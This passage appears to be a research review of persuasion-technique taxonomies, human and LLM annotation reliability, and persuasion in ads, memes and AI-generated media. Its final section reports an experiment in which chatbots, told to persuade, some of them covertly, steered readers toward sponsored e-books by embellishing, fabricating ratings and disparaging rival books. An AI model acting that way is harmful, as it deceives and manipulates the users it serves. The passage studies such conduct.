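Chen and Yang argue that their generic labels make persuasion "across multiple contexts comparable and replicable". If every platform has its own list of labels, researchers cannot tell whether pizza requests rely on evidence more than loan requests do, or whether an AI fund-raiser differs from a human one. A shared list also saves each new team from inventing its own.

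Some evidence suggests that a list of strategies can be useful well outside the field it was made for. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) applied the news scheme's six strategies to online debates, short arguments by people and LLMs, and the charity conversations. For each strategy, an LLM analysed how a message used it, then scored the message from 1 to 10. The researchers report that this improved predictions of which messages persuade and worked better than general instructions to reason about persuasiveness.

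That supports using the list to guide an LLM's reasoning, but it is weaker support for comparing the labels themselves. One version of the method averages the six scores, so a forceful personal attack raises a message's total just as a good justification does. "Attack on reputation" also probably means something different in a request for 30 cents for Save the Children than in a parliamentary debate.

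Chen and Yang's own corpus shows that a common list of categories may leave little to compare across sites. After they merged the rare labels, only evidence, impact and politeness remained on all three sites. Reciprocity remained on two, but their examples of it differ: an interest payment on r/borrow and a promise to pay it forward on the pizza forum. Scarcity also remained on two, and it includes hunger on the pizza forum and a loan listing that expires today on Kiva, which is much closer to Cialdini's meaning. If scarcity were associated with success on Kiva but not on the pizza forum, the two results would not conflict, because they would concern different appeals.

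A shared list can still work if researchers keep the specific labels as well and decide sentence by sentence which general category applies. Converting whole labels is too crude. Chen and Yang's rule that self-modeling belongs under commitment suits "I will donate to Save the Children myself", but it also puts the matching offer there, even though that offer raises the question of who owes what to whom. Researchers could also exchange samples, so that coders trained on loan requests label pizza requests and vice versa. If the two groups disagreed about reciprocity far more than coders within each group did, they would be using the same name for two different categories.

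## How reliably humans and models can apply the labels

One of the longest lists tested on LLMs is the Social Influence Technique Taxonomy (SITT), which has 58 techniques in nine categories. *Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) took most of the techniques from a review by Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, and nine experts sorted them into categories. Five categories roughly match Cialdini's principles: reciprocity, liking, authority, consistency and social norms. Scarcity is a single technique, "unavailability", in a sixth category, context. The other three categories cover the listener's self-image, emotions, and biased presentation of information.

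### A test of 58 techniques

The SITT corpus has 746 short dialogues, 159 written by GPT-4o and the rest taken from two existing collections. Eleven annotators with expertise in social influence labelled the corpus, each specialising in the techniques of two categories. The researchers assigned dialogues to annotators using GPT-4o's predictions of which categories each dialogue contained. This saved work, but if GPT-4o missed an appeal to reciprocity, the dialogue might never reach a specialist in reciprocity. The reference labels therefore probably omit some techniques, and a model that correctly identified them would be marked wrong.

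Five LLMs then labelled the dialogues in two steps. A model first named the categories it saw and then chose techniques, but only from those categories. These are the F1 scores for the original Polish dialogues:

| Model | Nine categories | 58 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| PLLuM 8x7B | 0.14 | 0.04 |

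The models mostly erred by leaving labels out. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet named a category, it was right 65% of the time, but it found only 34% of the categories the annotators marked. The instructions may partly explain the omissions. They warned the models not to "force it", because a text might contain no influence at all, yet the annotators found at least one technique in all but 43 dialogues.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never correctly identified 11 of the techniques in Polish, or 14 in English. Most of the 11 were rare, but that's-not-all occurred in 49 dialogues. SITT lists it under consistency, a category the model identified in only 8% of the dialogues containing it. None of the usual explanations of that's-not-all involves consistency. If the model classified the improved offer as a favour, it would have chosen reciprocity in the first step and could not have named the technique in the second.

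The model also failed on framing, default settings and "physiological arousal", which is a state of the listener's body and hard to see in a transcript. It did much better on "validation–persuasion" (F1 of 0.70, with 117 cases), in which a speaker admits that the listener's reluctance is understandable and then argues against it. Both steps appear in the speaker's words. The model found two of the five cases of foot-in-the-door and one of the seven of door-in-the-face.

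In the study by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, three specialists checked at least 10% of each annotator's labels against the definitions and accepted between 73% and 100% of those they checked, with an average of 87%. The researchers do not report how often two annotators independently chose the same techniques.

### How far people agree when they label independently

Members of the same team later measured how closely people agreed when they independently labelled 20 of the SITT techniques. For *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), they had the LLM DeepSeek-V3 write scenes in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and people edited the scenes to sound natural. Five people labelled each of the 1,021 texts: a parent, a teacher, a psychologist, a communication expert and an 18- or 19-year-old.

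In one scene, a mother objects to her son Kuba's ripped jeans. Two of the annotators chose these techniques:

| Technique | Young annotator | Communication expert |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory regret | yes | yes |
| That's how we do it here | yes | yes |
| Fear and anxiety | yes | no |
| Similarity | yes | no |
| Everyone knows it | no | yes |

The two annotators shared two of the five labels that either had used, an overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.4. The average across the whole collection was 0.36. The communication expert commented that "everyone knows it" referred to Kuba, who had told his mother that everyone wears such jeans. A rule about whose persuasion to label would have removed that disagreement, but could hardly settle whether the mother was arousing fear or only predicting regret. Annotators agreed far more on whether the teenager gave in (a kappa of 0.91 among those who felt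 able to judge).

The annotators also labelled 30 texts twice, with two weeks of other labelling in between. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, compared the two rounds using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two coders. Agreement between annotators was 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second. The psychologists and communication experts agreed somewhat more, at 0.38 and 0.41. Alpha between each annotator's own first and second sets of labels averaged only 0.44, so differences of viewpoint explain only part of the disagreement. Some annotators, though, may have changed a label because they had learned to apply the definitions better.

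Annotators kept about 75% of their door-in-the-face and flattery labels but only 41% of their liking labels, many of which they replaced with more specific ones. Liking is a feeling that coders have to guess at, unlike flattery, which is something a speaker does. Liking also did not form a separate group in the susceptibility questionnaires.

An AI wrote the first draft of all these texts, so the low agreement is relevant to AI-generated messages. The annotators had no human-written scenes to label, so the results cannot show whether AI writing is harder to label than human writing. In addition, most of the persuaders in the scenes were people, such as parents and classmates.

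### Checking a label and choosing one

The three LLMs that Petrova and colleagues used to label the charity conversations often disagreed, with a kappa of at most 0.54 for any pair. They had 41 persuasion labels and nine more for greetings and other small talk, and all three chose the same label for only 34.1% of turns. However, an expert who reviewed 100 of the main model's labels accepted 84.

The two results are compatible because the expert had an easier task than the models. An expert shown the earlier sentence "Most of the sound engineers we hear from have switched to these" can reasonably accept either "authority" or "social proof" as its label. Suppose 100 messages each support two labels equally well, and two coders pick between them at random. The coders will agree on about 50 messages, but an expert who checks either coder's work will accept all 100 labels. Seeing a label first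 may also make it seem more natural.

Something like this seems to have happened, because the three models agreed on only 34.1% of turns. If each turn had one right label and each model were right on 84% of turns, at least one model would be wrong on at most 48% of turns (three times 16%), so all three would agree on at least 52%. Part of the gap may have a different cause, since the expert checked only the main model, on a sample chosen to include all its labels, and the other two may be less accurate. But most of the 16 rejected labels were borderline cases, such as a turn labeled an emotional appeal that the expert considered an appeal to empathy, and the accepted labels must include many such cases too.

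Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that this was verification, not blind labelling, and report no kappa for it. They also compared the main model's labels with those that Wang and colleagues' assistants had assigned independently years earlier. The two lists of labels differ so much that they could compare only three broad classes (persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else), for which kappa was 0.51.

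An easy improvement would be to show the expert a rival model's label for half of the turns on which the models disagree, without saying which model it came from. If the expert accepted the rival labels nearly as often, the 84% acceptance rate would mean that the labels are plausible, but would be weak evidence that they are the best available. The check on the SITT annotators could reveal a label that did not fit its definition, but not a technique that the annotator had overlooked.

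### What the labels reveal about donations

The corpus records who donated, so Petrova and colleagues could test how well their labels predicted donations. The broad categories had very little predictive value, explaining about 1.5% of the variation in donating by pseudo R². This measures how much better a statistical model fits than one that uses only the overall donation rate. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that did not, a model using the categories would identify the one with the donation 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

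What the persuaders said may still have made a difference. The analysis recorded only whether a category occurred at least once in a conversation, and appeals to norms, morality or values occurred in 72% of conversations. Random labelling errors also tend to weaken any measured association.

Two individual techniques stood out. Reciprocity went with a higher donation rate, and guilt with one 23 percentage points lower.

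The whole gap for guilt could be due to reverse causation, in which the listener's reluctance leads the persuader to try guilt, instead of guilt causing the refusal. Imagine 1,000 conversations in which guilt has no effect at all:

- 800 listeners are fairly willing, and 472 of them donate (59%). Nobody tries guilt on them.
- 200 listeners are reluctant, and 66 of them donate (33%). Persuaders try guilt on half of them.

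Of the 100 people who hear a guilt appeal, 33 (33%) donate. Of the other 900, 505 (56%) donate. The gap is 23 points, as in the real data, even though the guilt appeal did not affect whether anyone donated.

The timing of the guilt appeals gives some support to this explanation:

| First attempt to induce guilt | Conversations | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 913 | 56.0% |
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
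| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |

Only the conversations where guilt came late differed significantly from those without guilt. A persuader who tries guilt at the end has probably already met resistance, but guilt could also do more harm late in a conversation because the listener has no time to get over her annoyance.

Petrova and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adjusting for how positive and interested the listener sounded. Guilt appeals were still associated with 40% lower odds of donating. But they averaged the listener's tone over the whole conversation, including replies to the guilt appeal, so the average may include some of guilt's effect and is a poor measure of how reluctant the listener was beforehand. Averaging only the replies before the first guilt appeal would be better, and randomly assigning persuaders to use or avoid guilt would be better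 still.

### Counting a rare technique

Labelling errors cause a different problem when researchers want to know how common a technique is. Suppose 2% of 10,000 messages use scarcity, and a labeller catches 80% of the true cases but wrongly flags 5% of the other messages:

| | Uses scarcity | Does not use scarcity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
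| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The labeller marks 650 messages (6.5%) as using scarcity, more than three times the true number, and 490 of those labels (75%) are wrong. Most are wrong because the 5% error rate applies to the 9,800 messages that don't use scarcity, while the 80% detection rate applies to only the 200 that do.

Anyone who knows the two rates can correct the count. If *p* is the true share, the reported share has to be 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives:

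true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

= (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02

This recovers the true rate of 2%, but it does not show which of the 650 flagged messages were flagged correctly.

The correction is also very sensitive to the false-flag rate. Suppose researchers test the labeller on 300 messages known not to use scarcity, and it flags 15 of them. The estimated rate is 5%, but the real rate could easily be between 2.5% and 7.5%. The formula would give a true share of about 5% if the rate were 2.5%, and a negative share if it were 7.5%.

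For a rare technique, reading the flagged messages is often a better use of time. If researchers read 300 of the 650 flagged messages, they will find that about a quarter actually use the technique. The labeller has therefore correctly flagged about 1.6% of all messages, so the true share is probably at least that high. Missed cases are harder to estimate, because a random sample of 300 unflagged messages would contain only about one.

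Uncorrected counts can also distort comparisons. If human sellers never used scarcity and an AI used it in 2% of its messages, this labeller would report 5% for the humans and 6.5% for the AI. The AI would appear to use scarcity slightly more often, when only the AI used it. And if the labeller makes more errors on AI text than on human text, the reported shares would differ even if humans and the AI used scarcity equally often. Researchers need to measure the error rates separately for each kind of text.

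In SITT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found all three cases of unavailability in the Polish dialogues, but only 20% of its labels for that technique were correct, so it must have reported 15 cases. The annotators marked guilt in 234 dialogues and similarity in 5, but we can calculate from the model's published scores that it reported guilt about 84 times and similarity roughly 60 to 80 times. Someone who relied on the model alone would conclude that the two techniques were about equally common. Some of the extra similarity labels may be correct, because the answer key has gaps, but correct labels are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

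Requiring several models to agree reduces false flags. Salvi and colleagues kept only unanimous labels because their models generally agreed less with each other than their human coders did. This rule misses every case that even one model fails to label.

Very low counts also need careful interpretation. Petrova and colleagues' main model labelled only two of the 10,600 turns as scarcity. So it made at most two false positives, but the count doesn't measure how many cases it missed. Because each turn could have only one label, the model could have missed scarcity in turns that also used another technique.

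### Shorter lists and purpose-built ones

Coders agree more when the labels are broader. For Petrova and colleagues' models, kappa rose to between 0.66 and 0.75 when they only labeled each turn as persuasion or ordinary conversation management. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compared an automatic propaganda detector with three human annotators on 200 articles. Kappa between the detector and each annotator was at least 0.86 for whether an article was propaganda. It was lower for single techniques, ranging from 0.70–0.75 for loaded language to 0.03–0.37 for casting doubt.

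Broader labels can improve agreement, but they also convey less information. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used only Aristotle's three categories to label replies in online debates. Two people reached a kappa of 0.66, much higher than the agreement on SITT techniques. But about 97% of the replies contained logos, or an appeal to reason, so that label is almost useless for telling replies apart.

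Broad labels can also be hard to apply. Piskorski and colleagues gave five LLMs single sentences from the Slavic corpus and asked which of the six strategies each contained. F1 was between 0.25 and 0.40. The models did worst on strategies such as distraction, as one would expect, because recognizing a change of subject requires knowing the previous subject. Showing the models the preceding sentences might help more than shortening the list of strategies further.

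When a list of techniques is long, a tool's score can depend on how researchers average the results. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights 23 techniques in online text. Its F1 is 0.42 when every case counts equally, so that common techniques dominate, but only 0.24 when every technique counts equally. The tool may satisfy a user who mainly wants to find loaded language, but someone looking for a rare technique should expect many errors.

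Purpose-built lists seem to be easier to apply reliably than borrowed ones. Salvi and colleagues' human coders used 11 techniques designed for chatbots that sell books and reached an average kappa of 0.87. *BanglaRhet* (Sen and Chowdhury, 2026) uses seven labels made for political speech in Bangla, including blame assignment, calls to unity and "none". Sen and Chowdhury both labelled 500 passages and reached a kappa of 0.71 before discussing their differences. Their best model had an F1 of 0.66.

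These results don't prove that fitting the list to the material helped. Both lists are short, and Sen and Chowdhury wrote the definitions themselves and practised together until their disagreements subsided. Their model was also trained on thousands of labelled passages, whereas the models in the SITT test were given only definitions and examples. Before testing, Sen and Chowdhury removed about 7,600 passages with the most common combinations of labels, so their F1 measures performance on a more balanced collection than real political speech. A fair comparison would have the same coders apply a borrowed list and a purpose-built one of equal length to the same messages.

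Some researchers shorten the lists of techniques they borrow. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to influence each other, leaves out deception and coercion techniques that are unrealistic in its setting or too hard to tell apart reliably. This probably improves agreement between coders, but an agent could still use a technique they have no label for.

### What newer models have changed

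The SITT scores come from 2024 models, and Petrova and colleagues chose models small enough to run on their own computers. Much stronger models now exist, so neither set of scores is a good estimate of what LLMs can do today. Even *Unmasking Propaganda*, a comparison from October 2026, includes models as old as GPT-3.5. Versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus reached an F1 of about 0.5 on the propaganda techniques in that comparison. Scores on some techniques differed widely between models. On loaded language, for example, Claude Sonnet scored 0.89 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.49.

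In the newest study of SITT's techniques, Markiewicz and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the scenes about teenagers. With only the instructions, the model's labels had an average overlap of 0.38 with the majority labels, which are those chosen by at least three of the five annotators. Adding 30 labelled examples to the prompt raised the overlap to 0.54. The overlap between pairs of annotators was only 0.36, but this does not mean that the model labels better than people. Majority labels leave out each person's more unusual choices, so a typical annotator would probably also match them better than she matches another individual.

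The improvement suggests that some earlier failures came from poor instructions. A definition of "labeling" leaves room for interpretation, and 30 examples show how a particular group of people applies it. But the examples don't make that group's choices the only reasonable ones. These annotators disagreed with their own earlier labels so often that even a perfect model would get a mediocre score against any one of them.

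Newer models may also agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In the study by Chen, Chen and Li, kappa was 0.82 between GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but 0.57 and 0.74 between GPT-5.1 and the two people. The models may have learned similar tendencies from similar training data, so a study that uses several LLMs as independent coders could overestimate how reliable its labels are.

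Two experts labelled AI replies for *Spontaneous Persuasion*. Their kappa was 0.85 when the researchers pooled all the labels and 0.60 when each technique counted equally, so the experts agreed less on the rarer techniques. GPT-5 mini reported more techniques than the experts did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported fewer. A researcher who used only GPT-5 mini would therefore find more persuasion in the same replies than one who used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and would need a sample of human labels to find out how much was really there.

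## Persuasion categories for images, memes and video

A shop can state in words that only two pairs of headphones are left. A photograph of a nearly empty shelf is less clear, because the shop may just be slow to restock. Researchers who applied the text categories to pictures therefore had to decide how much a coder may infer from an image.

### Labelled advertisements

*Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first collection of advertising images with persuasion labels. The team labelled 3,000 advertisements using 20 strategies in nine groups, which they drew from psychology, marketing and earlier text collections, including Chen and Yang's. Scarcity, reciprocity, authority and social proof each have a label. Foot-in-the-door has one too, although it requires two requests in sequence, which a single picture can hardly make. Liking has no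 label of its own. The nearest are anthropomorphism, which makes a brand seem human, and a group of "emotions" that includes cheerful, fashionable and feminine.

Coders could give each advertisement up to three labels. If they saw more than three strategies, they kept the three that covered the largest area of the picture. Area is convenient for training a vision program but a poor guide to importance, since a small "last day" in the corner may persuade more buyers than the beach photo behind it. Of the advertisements that used scarcity, 92% also used another strategy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a strategy often occupies only the words or only the picture, which leaves the other free for another strategy.

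Kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, averaged 0.55. Kumar and colleagues divide this by 0.76, the highest value they consider possible given how unevenly the labels were used, and report the result, 0.72, as substantial agreement. The original 0.55 is the better guide, because coders also disagree when one uses a label more often than another.

Their program named a correct strategy for 59.2% of the test images, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Without access to the words in the advertisement, it scored 54.8%. With only 250 test images, the difference is 11 advertisements, which is weak evidence of how much the words matter. The labels record only which strategies the advertiser attempted, not whether anyone bought the product.

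For video, *A Video Is Worth 4096 Tokens* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2023) uses 11 strategies from the same list, plus "unclear". The annotators were not experts, so they answered 15 yes/no questions, such as whether the video showed customer reviews, and the researchers derived the labels from the answers. This is a good way to keep annotators to what they can see. Even so, the researchers discarded videos on which annotators agreed less than 60%, which left 1,002 of 2,203. The remaining videos are the clearer cases, so a program would probably do worse on ordinary advertisements than on these.

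The classifier that did best on these videos was trained on short stories about them. Other software described the frames, read the text on screen and transcribed the speech, and an LLM turned all this into the stories. The classifier named a correct strategy 65% of the time, while two models trained on the videos themselves scored 5% and 11%, about as well as guessing. The text categories evidently work on video once it has been converted to text, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice, such as whether someone saying "only two left" sounds bored or alarmed.

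More recent work often replaces fixed labels with open questions. *AdsQA* (2025) tests models with questions about 1,544 video advertisements, including which persuasion strategies the ads use. *AD-MIR* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2024 model o1 gave fully correct answers to about a third of the questions and at least partly correct answers to about half.

### Memes

In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues adapted the propaganda scheme for news to 950 memes from Facebook. Of their 22 techniques, 20 can occur in words or pictures. The other two, appeals to strong emotions and transfer, apply only to images. Transfer links a person or idea to something the audience already admires or hates. One meme does this by putting a hammer and sickle beside two Republican politicians.

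Coders labelled the words first and then the whole meme. The team also used the collection for a contest, described in *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), which gives the number of memes with each technique:

| Technique | Words only | Whole meme |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 489 | 492 |
| Smears | 263 | 602 |
| Glittering generalities (appeals to virtues) | 44 | 112 |
| Appeal to authority | 22 | 35 |
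| Bandwagon (social proof) | 5 | 5 |
| Transfer | not used | 95 |

Loaded language depends on wording, so seeing the picture adds almost no labels. The number of smears more than doubles, perhaps because a harmless caption can become an attack when placed over someone's face. The totals were unlikely to fall, though, because coders in the second round saw the agreed text labels and looked for what the picture added. They never labelled the pictures alone, since the words were part of the image, so the counts don't show whether a smear is in the picture itself or needs both picture and words.

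The high agreement score, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, probably overstates how much the coders would agree independently, because it compares their individual labels with final labels they had helped to settle in discussion. In the contest, the best program reached an F1 of 0.58 on whole memes, against 0.35 for one that always answered "smears". When every technique counted equally, the best score was only 0.27.

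The meme collection would be of little use for training a program to recognise sales techniques, because it has only five cases of bandwagon and no label for scarcity or reciprocity.

### A crowd and a countdown clock

Suppose an advertisement shows a crowd outside a shop and a clock counting down from 01:47:12. The text reads "Headphones half price until midnight."

| What the coder sees | Principle | Reason |
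|---|---|---|
| The crowd | social proof, at most | Many people want something, but it could be a concert. |
| The clock | none | It could be timing a race. |
| The words | scarcity (limited time) | The offer ends at midnight. |
| The clock and the words | scarcity (limited time) | The clock shows how little time is left. |
| The crowd and the words | social proof and scarcity (high demand) | The crowd wants these headphones and may buy them all. |

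The advertisement conveys high-demand scarcity only through the words and picture together, because the words don't mention limited stock and the picture doesn't show what is for sale. In the cookie experiment, demand from other people made a scarce cookie more attractive, so this combination may well add to the advertisement's effect. But Kumar and colleagues' list has only one label for scarcity, and the words alone already qualify for it, so a coder couldn't record what the combination adds. A coder using the meme list could record only the bandwagon appeal.

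Changing the words can also remove a principle that the image conveyed. If the text were "Skip the queue and order online by midnight", the same crowd would be a nuisance to avoid. A program that labels every crowd as social proof would misclassify this advertisement.

### What viewers find persuasive

*PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) records how viewers responded to 28,454 images, which the advertisement and meme labels don't do for theirs. The image generator DALL-E made about half of the images, and the rest were found through Google. Each image supports one of 596 messages, such as "Do not smoke", using one of nine strategies. Only one strategy, bandwagon, is among Cialdini's principles. The others show a consequence, an emotion or how the viewer would look to other people, each in a positive and a negative version.

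A total of 2,521 people in South Korea rated how strongly the images motivated them to follow the message, from 0 to 10. The message seems to have mattered a great deal. Images for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, compared with 1.70 for "Do squats". Each person rated images for only one message, so each message had about four raters. A low score may mean that the picture was weak, or just that those few raters didn't want to do what the message asked.

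*Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) used these ratings to test models that can read both images and text. Park and Kim kept only the 562 image-message pairs that all four raters had scored from 8 to 10 or from 0 to 2. The models then classified each image as persuasive or not. In this table, precision is the share of images a model classified as persuasive that the raters also found persuasive, and recall is the share of images the raters found persuasive that the model also classified as persuasive.

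| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70% | 51% | 99% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 | 64% | 46% | 89% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60% | 44% | 97% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55% | 41% | 90% | 0.56 |

The scores imply that 178 of the images were persuasive and 384 were not. A program that called every image unpersuasive would have been right 68% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5. GPT-5 missed only two of the persuasive images, but it labeled 169 of the unpersuasive ones as persuasive.

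To find out what misled the models, Park and Kim measured nine "visual persuasive factors". These cover colour and brightness, the placement of important areas in the frame, and whether the image contains a person, some text or a key object named in the message. Images with the key object had more than three times the odds of being rated persuasive. Images with text had lower ratings, and the presence of a person made no significant difference. But all four models were more likely to call an image persuasive if it contained a person. Three of them were also more likely to mistake an unpersuasive image for a persuasive one if it contained the key object.

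The factors do help predict which images persuade. Given one persuasive and one unpersuasive image, a simple statistical model would pick the persuasive one 72% of the time from the factors alone, 79% from GPT-5's answers alone and 85% from both. However, the ratings partly reflect the messages, and some messages are easier to draw than others. If people favoured behaviours that involve a recognisable object, the object would predict high ratings even if it did nothing to persuade them. Comparing persuasive and unpersuasive images for the same message would remove this problem.

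### A coffee machine is not an argument

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in the reasons models give. The study used about 1,000 AI-generated images from Kim and colleagues' collection, keeping only those on which at least three quarters of the raters' votes agreed. One image shows a well-equipped kitchen for the message "Make coffee at home". A model called it persuasive because the kitchen had a coffee machine. The raters had scored it 4, 9, 5 and 3, so most were unpersuaded, though one apparently agreed with the model.

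Lee and colleagues call this the "message-relevance shortcut". The model finds something related to the message and treats its presence as proof that the image persuades. The four models they tested scored between 51% and 65% when they answered directly, where guessing would score 50%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first lowered three of the scores, by up to 8 percentage points. The four models are small, though, and models much stronger than GPT-5 now exist.

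Going straight from an object to a label is a reasoning error, because most people who drink coffee already know what a coffee machine looks like, and seeing one gives them no new reason to make coffee at home. It is also a labelling error, because showing an object is not in itself a persuasion technique. The image uses the consequence strategy only if it shows something that follows from making coffee at home, such as money saved or a relaxed morning. A model that takes this shortcut will find techniques that aren't there, such as social proof in the crowd that the advertisement tells people to avoid.

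An image can be correctly labelled with a persuasion technique and still not persuade. The crowd in the original headphone advertisement is social proof, but a customer who already owns good headphones may ignore it. Researchers who let a model decide whether images are persuasive could therefore be counting recognisable objects. In Park and Kim's test, GPT-5 called 61% of the images persuasive when the true share was 32%. Requiring several models to agree might not help much, since all four models called too many images persuasive.

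Better instructions helped a little. When Park and Kim told the models that a factor was only a clue to weigh in context, false positives usually fell. When they instead told the models which objects in the image matched the message, F1 fell for all four models, perhaps because the list drew more attention to the objects. Lee and colleagues raised scores to 73–76% by training their models on explanations that often included evidence both for and against an image. Training on the correct answers alone raised scores to 72–75%, so most of the improvement probably came from learning the raters' standards rather than from better reasoning.

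### Colour, composition, faces and voices

Cialdini's principles do not cover warm colours, well-composed photographs or rhyming slogans. *A³* (2026), a study of advertising aesthetics, argues that research on advertisements has overlooked layout, colour harmony and the tone of the text. Some visual features may only make a persuasion technique more noticeable, as a bright border around "last day" seems to do. Others may persuade on their own. If a charity photographs the same child in cold or warm light, the light may change what the viewer feels, and there is no separate appeal for it to emphasise.

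Composition also affects what people look at. If a woman in an advertisement looks towards the price, viewers may follow her gaze and notice the price sooner. A coder could apply the label "liking" if she is attractive, but would have no label for where she is looking. Park and Kim's factors come closer to capturing this effect because they include estimates of which parts of an image attract attention, but they record only whether people are present.

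The person shown in an image may also affect how persuasive it is. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) changed the race of the main character in advertisements and had models judge which version was more persuasive. An AI-generated picture of a customer recommending a mattress counts as social proof even though the customer doesn't exist. Invented written testimonials raise the same problem.

AI agents that shop for people may respond to still other features. *Visual Persuasion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, edits product photos step by step to find which changes affect these agents' choices. This approach needs no list of principles in advance, so it could reveal influences that nobody has named yet.

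### AI-generated pictures, video and speech

Few studies label AI-generated images or video by persuasion technique, and studies that do so for synthetic speech seem even rarer. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection covered here, with 62,160 images and 4,756 videos made for 450 conversations. Its commercial and behavioural conversations use Cialdini's original six principles, and those that spread misinformation use Aristotle's three appeals. An LLM turned each persuasive message into instructions for an image or video, which generators such as Google's Veo 3 then produced.

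Here too, the labels are based on the plan for each picture rather than the finished picture. Three people checked 125 examples and found that nearly all matched the instructions, but a picture can match its instructions without viewers recognising scarcity or reciprocity in it. A better check would show the pictures, with and without the accompanying words, to coders who don't know the intended principle. If they could identify it only with the words, the label would apply to the message rather than the picture.

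Qiu and colleagues tested the messages on six AI models, not on people. Pictures and videos made the messages more effective than text alone, and a written description of the picture had a smaller effect. Reciprocity and consistency worked best in the commercial and behavioural conversations, while credibility and logic worked best for misinformation. The misinformation conversations used Aristotle's list, which doesn't include reciprocity, so the results don't show how well reciprocity works for spreading misinformation.

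## What AI systems write when they are told to persuade

In many collections of AI-written persuasion, researchers chose the technique and a model carried it out, so the labels cannot show which techniques a model would choose on its own. To find that out, researchers have to give the model a goal without specifying a method, then label what it writes. Salvi and colleagues did this with chatbots that recommended e-books, and also recorded which book each person chose.

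### Selling sponsored books

The 2,012 participants were regular e-book readers in the United States. Each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Salvi and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments in early 2026. The first covered the top three rows of this table and the second the other two.

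| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the figure to 61.2%, 34 points higher than for the chatbot that only put the sponsored book first. This comparison is fairer than the one with the search page, whose figure was just over a third as high. Replacing the search page with a chatbot had added about 4 points, which could easily be chance.

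Salvi and colleagues predicted that labels would reduce the effect, but the labels made no significant difference. The estimated drop was 5.7 points, and the results are compatible with anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise. Labels may therefore reduce the effect somewhat, but most of it remained.

Readers who noticed bias named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and readers who noticed nothing scored zero. Only 22.3% of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it tried to hide the persuasion. Those who did notice usually named the right books, so the difficulty was in noticing the bias. Scores were low even with labels on the screen, perhaps because readers did not consider a labelled promotion to be chatbot bias.

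Afterwards, readers could swap their book for one dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. The result does suggest that persuaded readers valued their books about as much as other readers did. But most people preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they cannot have wanted their books very much. People may be easier to steer when they care little about the choice.

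### Eleven techniques made for this material

Salvi and colleagues did not start from Cialdini's list. Two researchers read sample conversations, wrote free notes on each book description and grouped the notes into categories. They repeated this on new conversations until the categories stopped changing. The final list has six promotional techniques and five disparaging ones, shown here with examples from the coding instructions:

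| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| **Promotional** | |
| Positive amplification | "An absolute masterpiece" |
| Social proof | "a beloved modern classic" |
| Personalisation | "perfect for your taste in dark thrillers" |
| Embellishment | "Critics consider this a must-read" (the catalogue can't confirm it) |
| Hard fabrication | giving a book rated 3.6 a rating of 4.5 |
| Sponsorship legitimisation | "This book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception." |
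| **Disparaging** | |
| Active hedging | "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone" |
| Understated description | "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" |
| Negative contrast | calling a book slower than another on offer |
| Negative embellishment | "readers often find the middle section drags" (the catalogue can't confirm it) |
| Negative fabrication | saying that a book rated 4.6 has "mixed reviews" |

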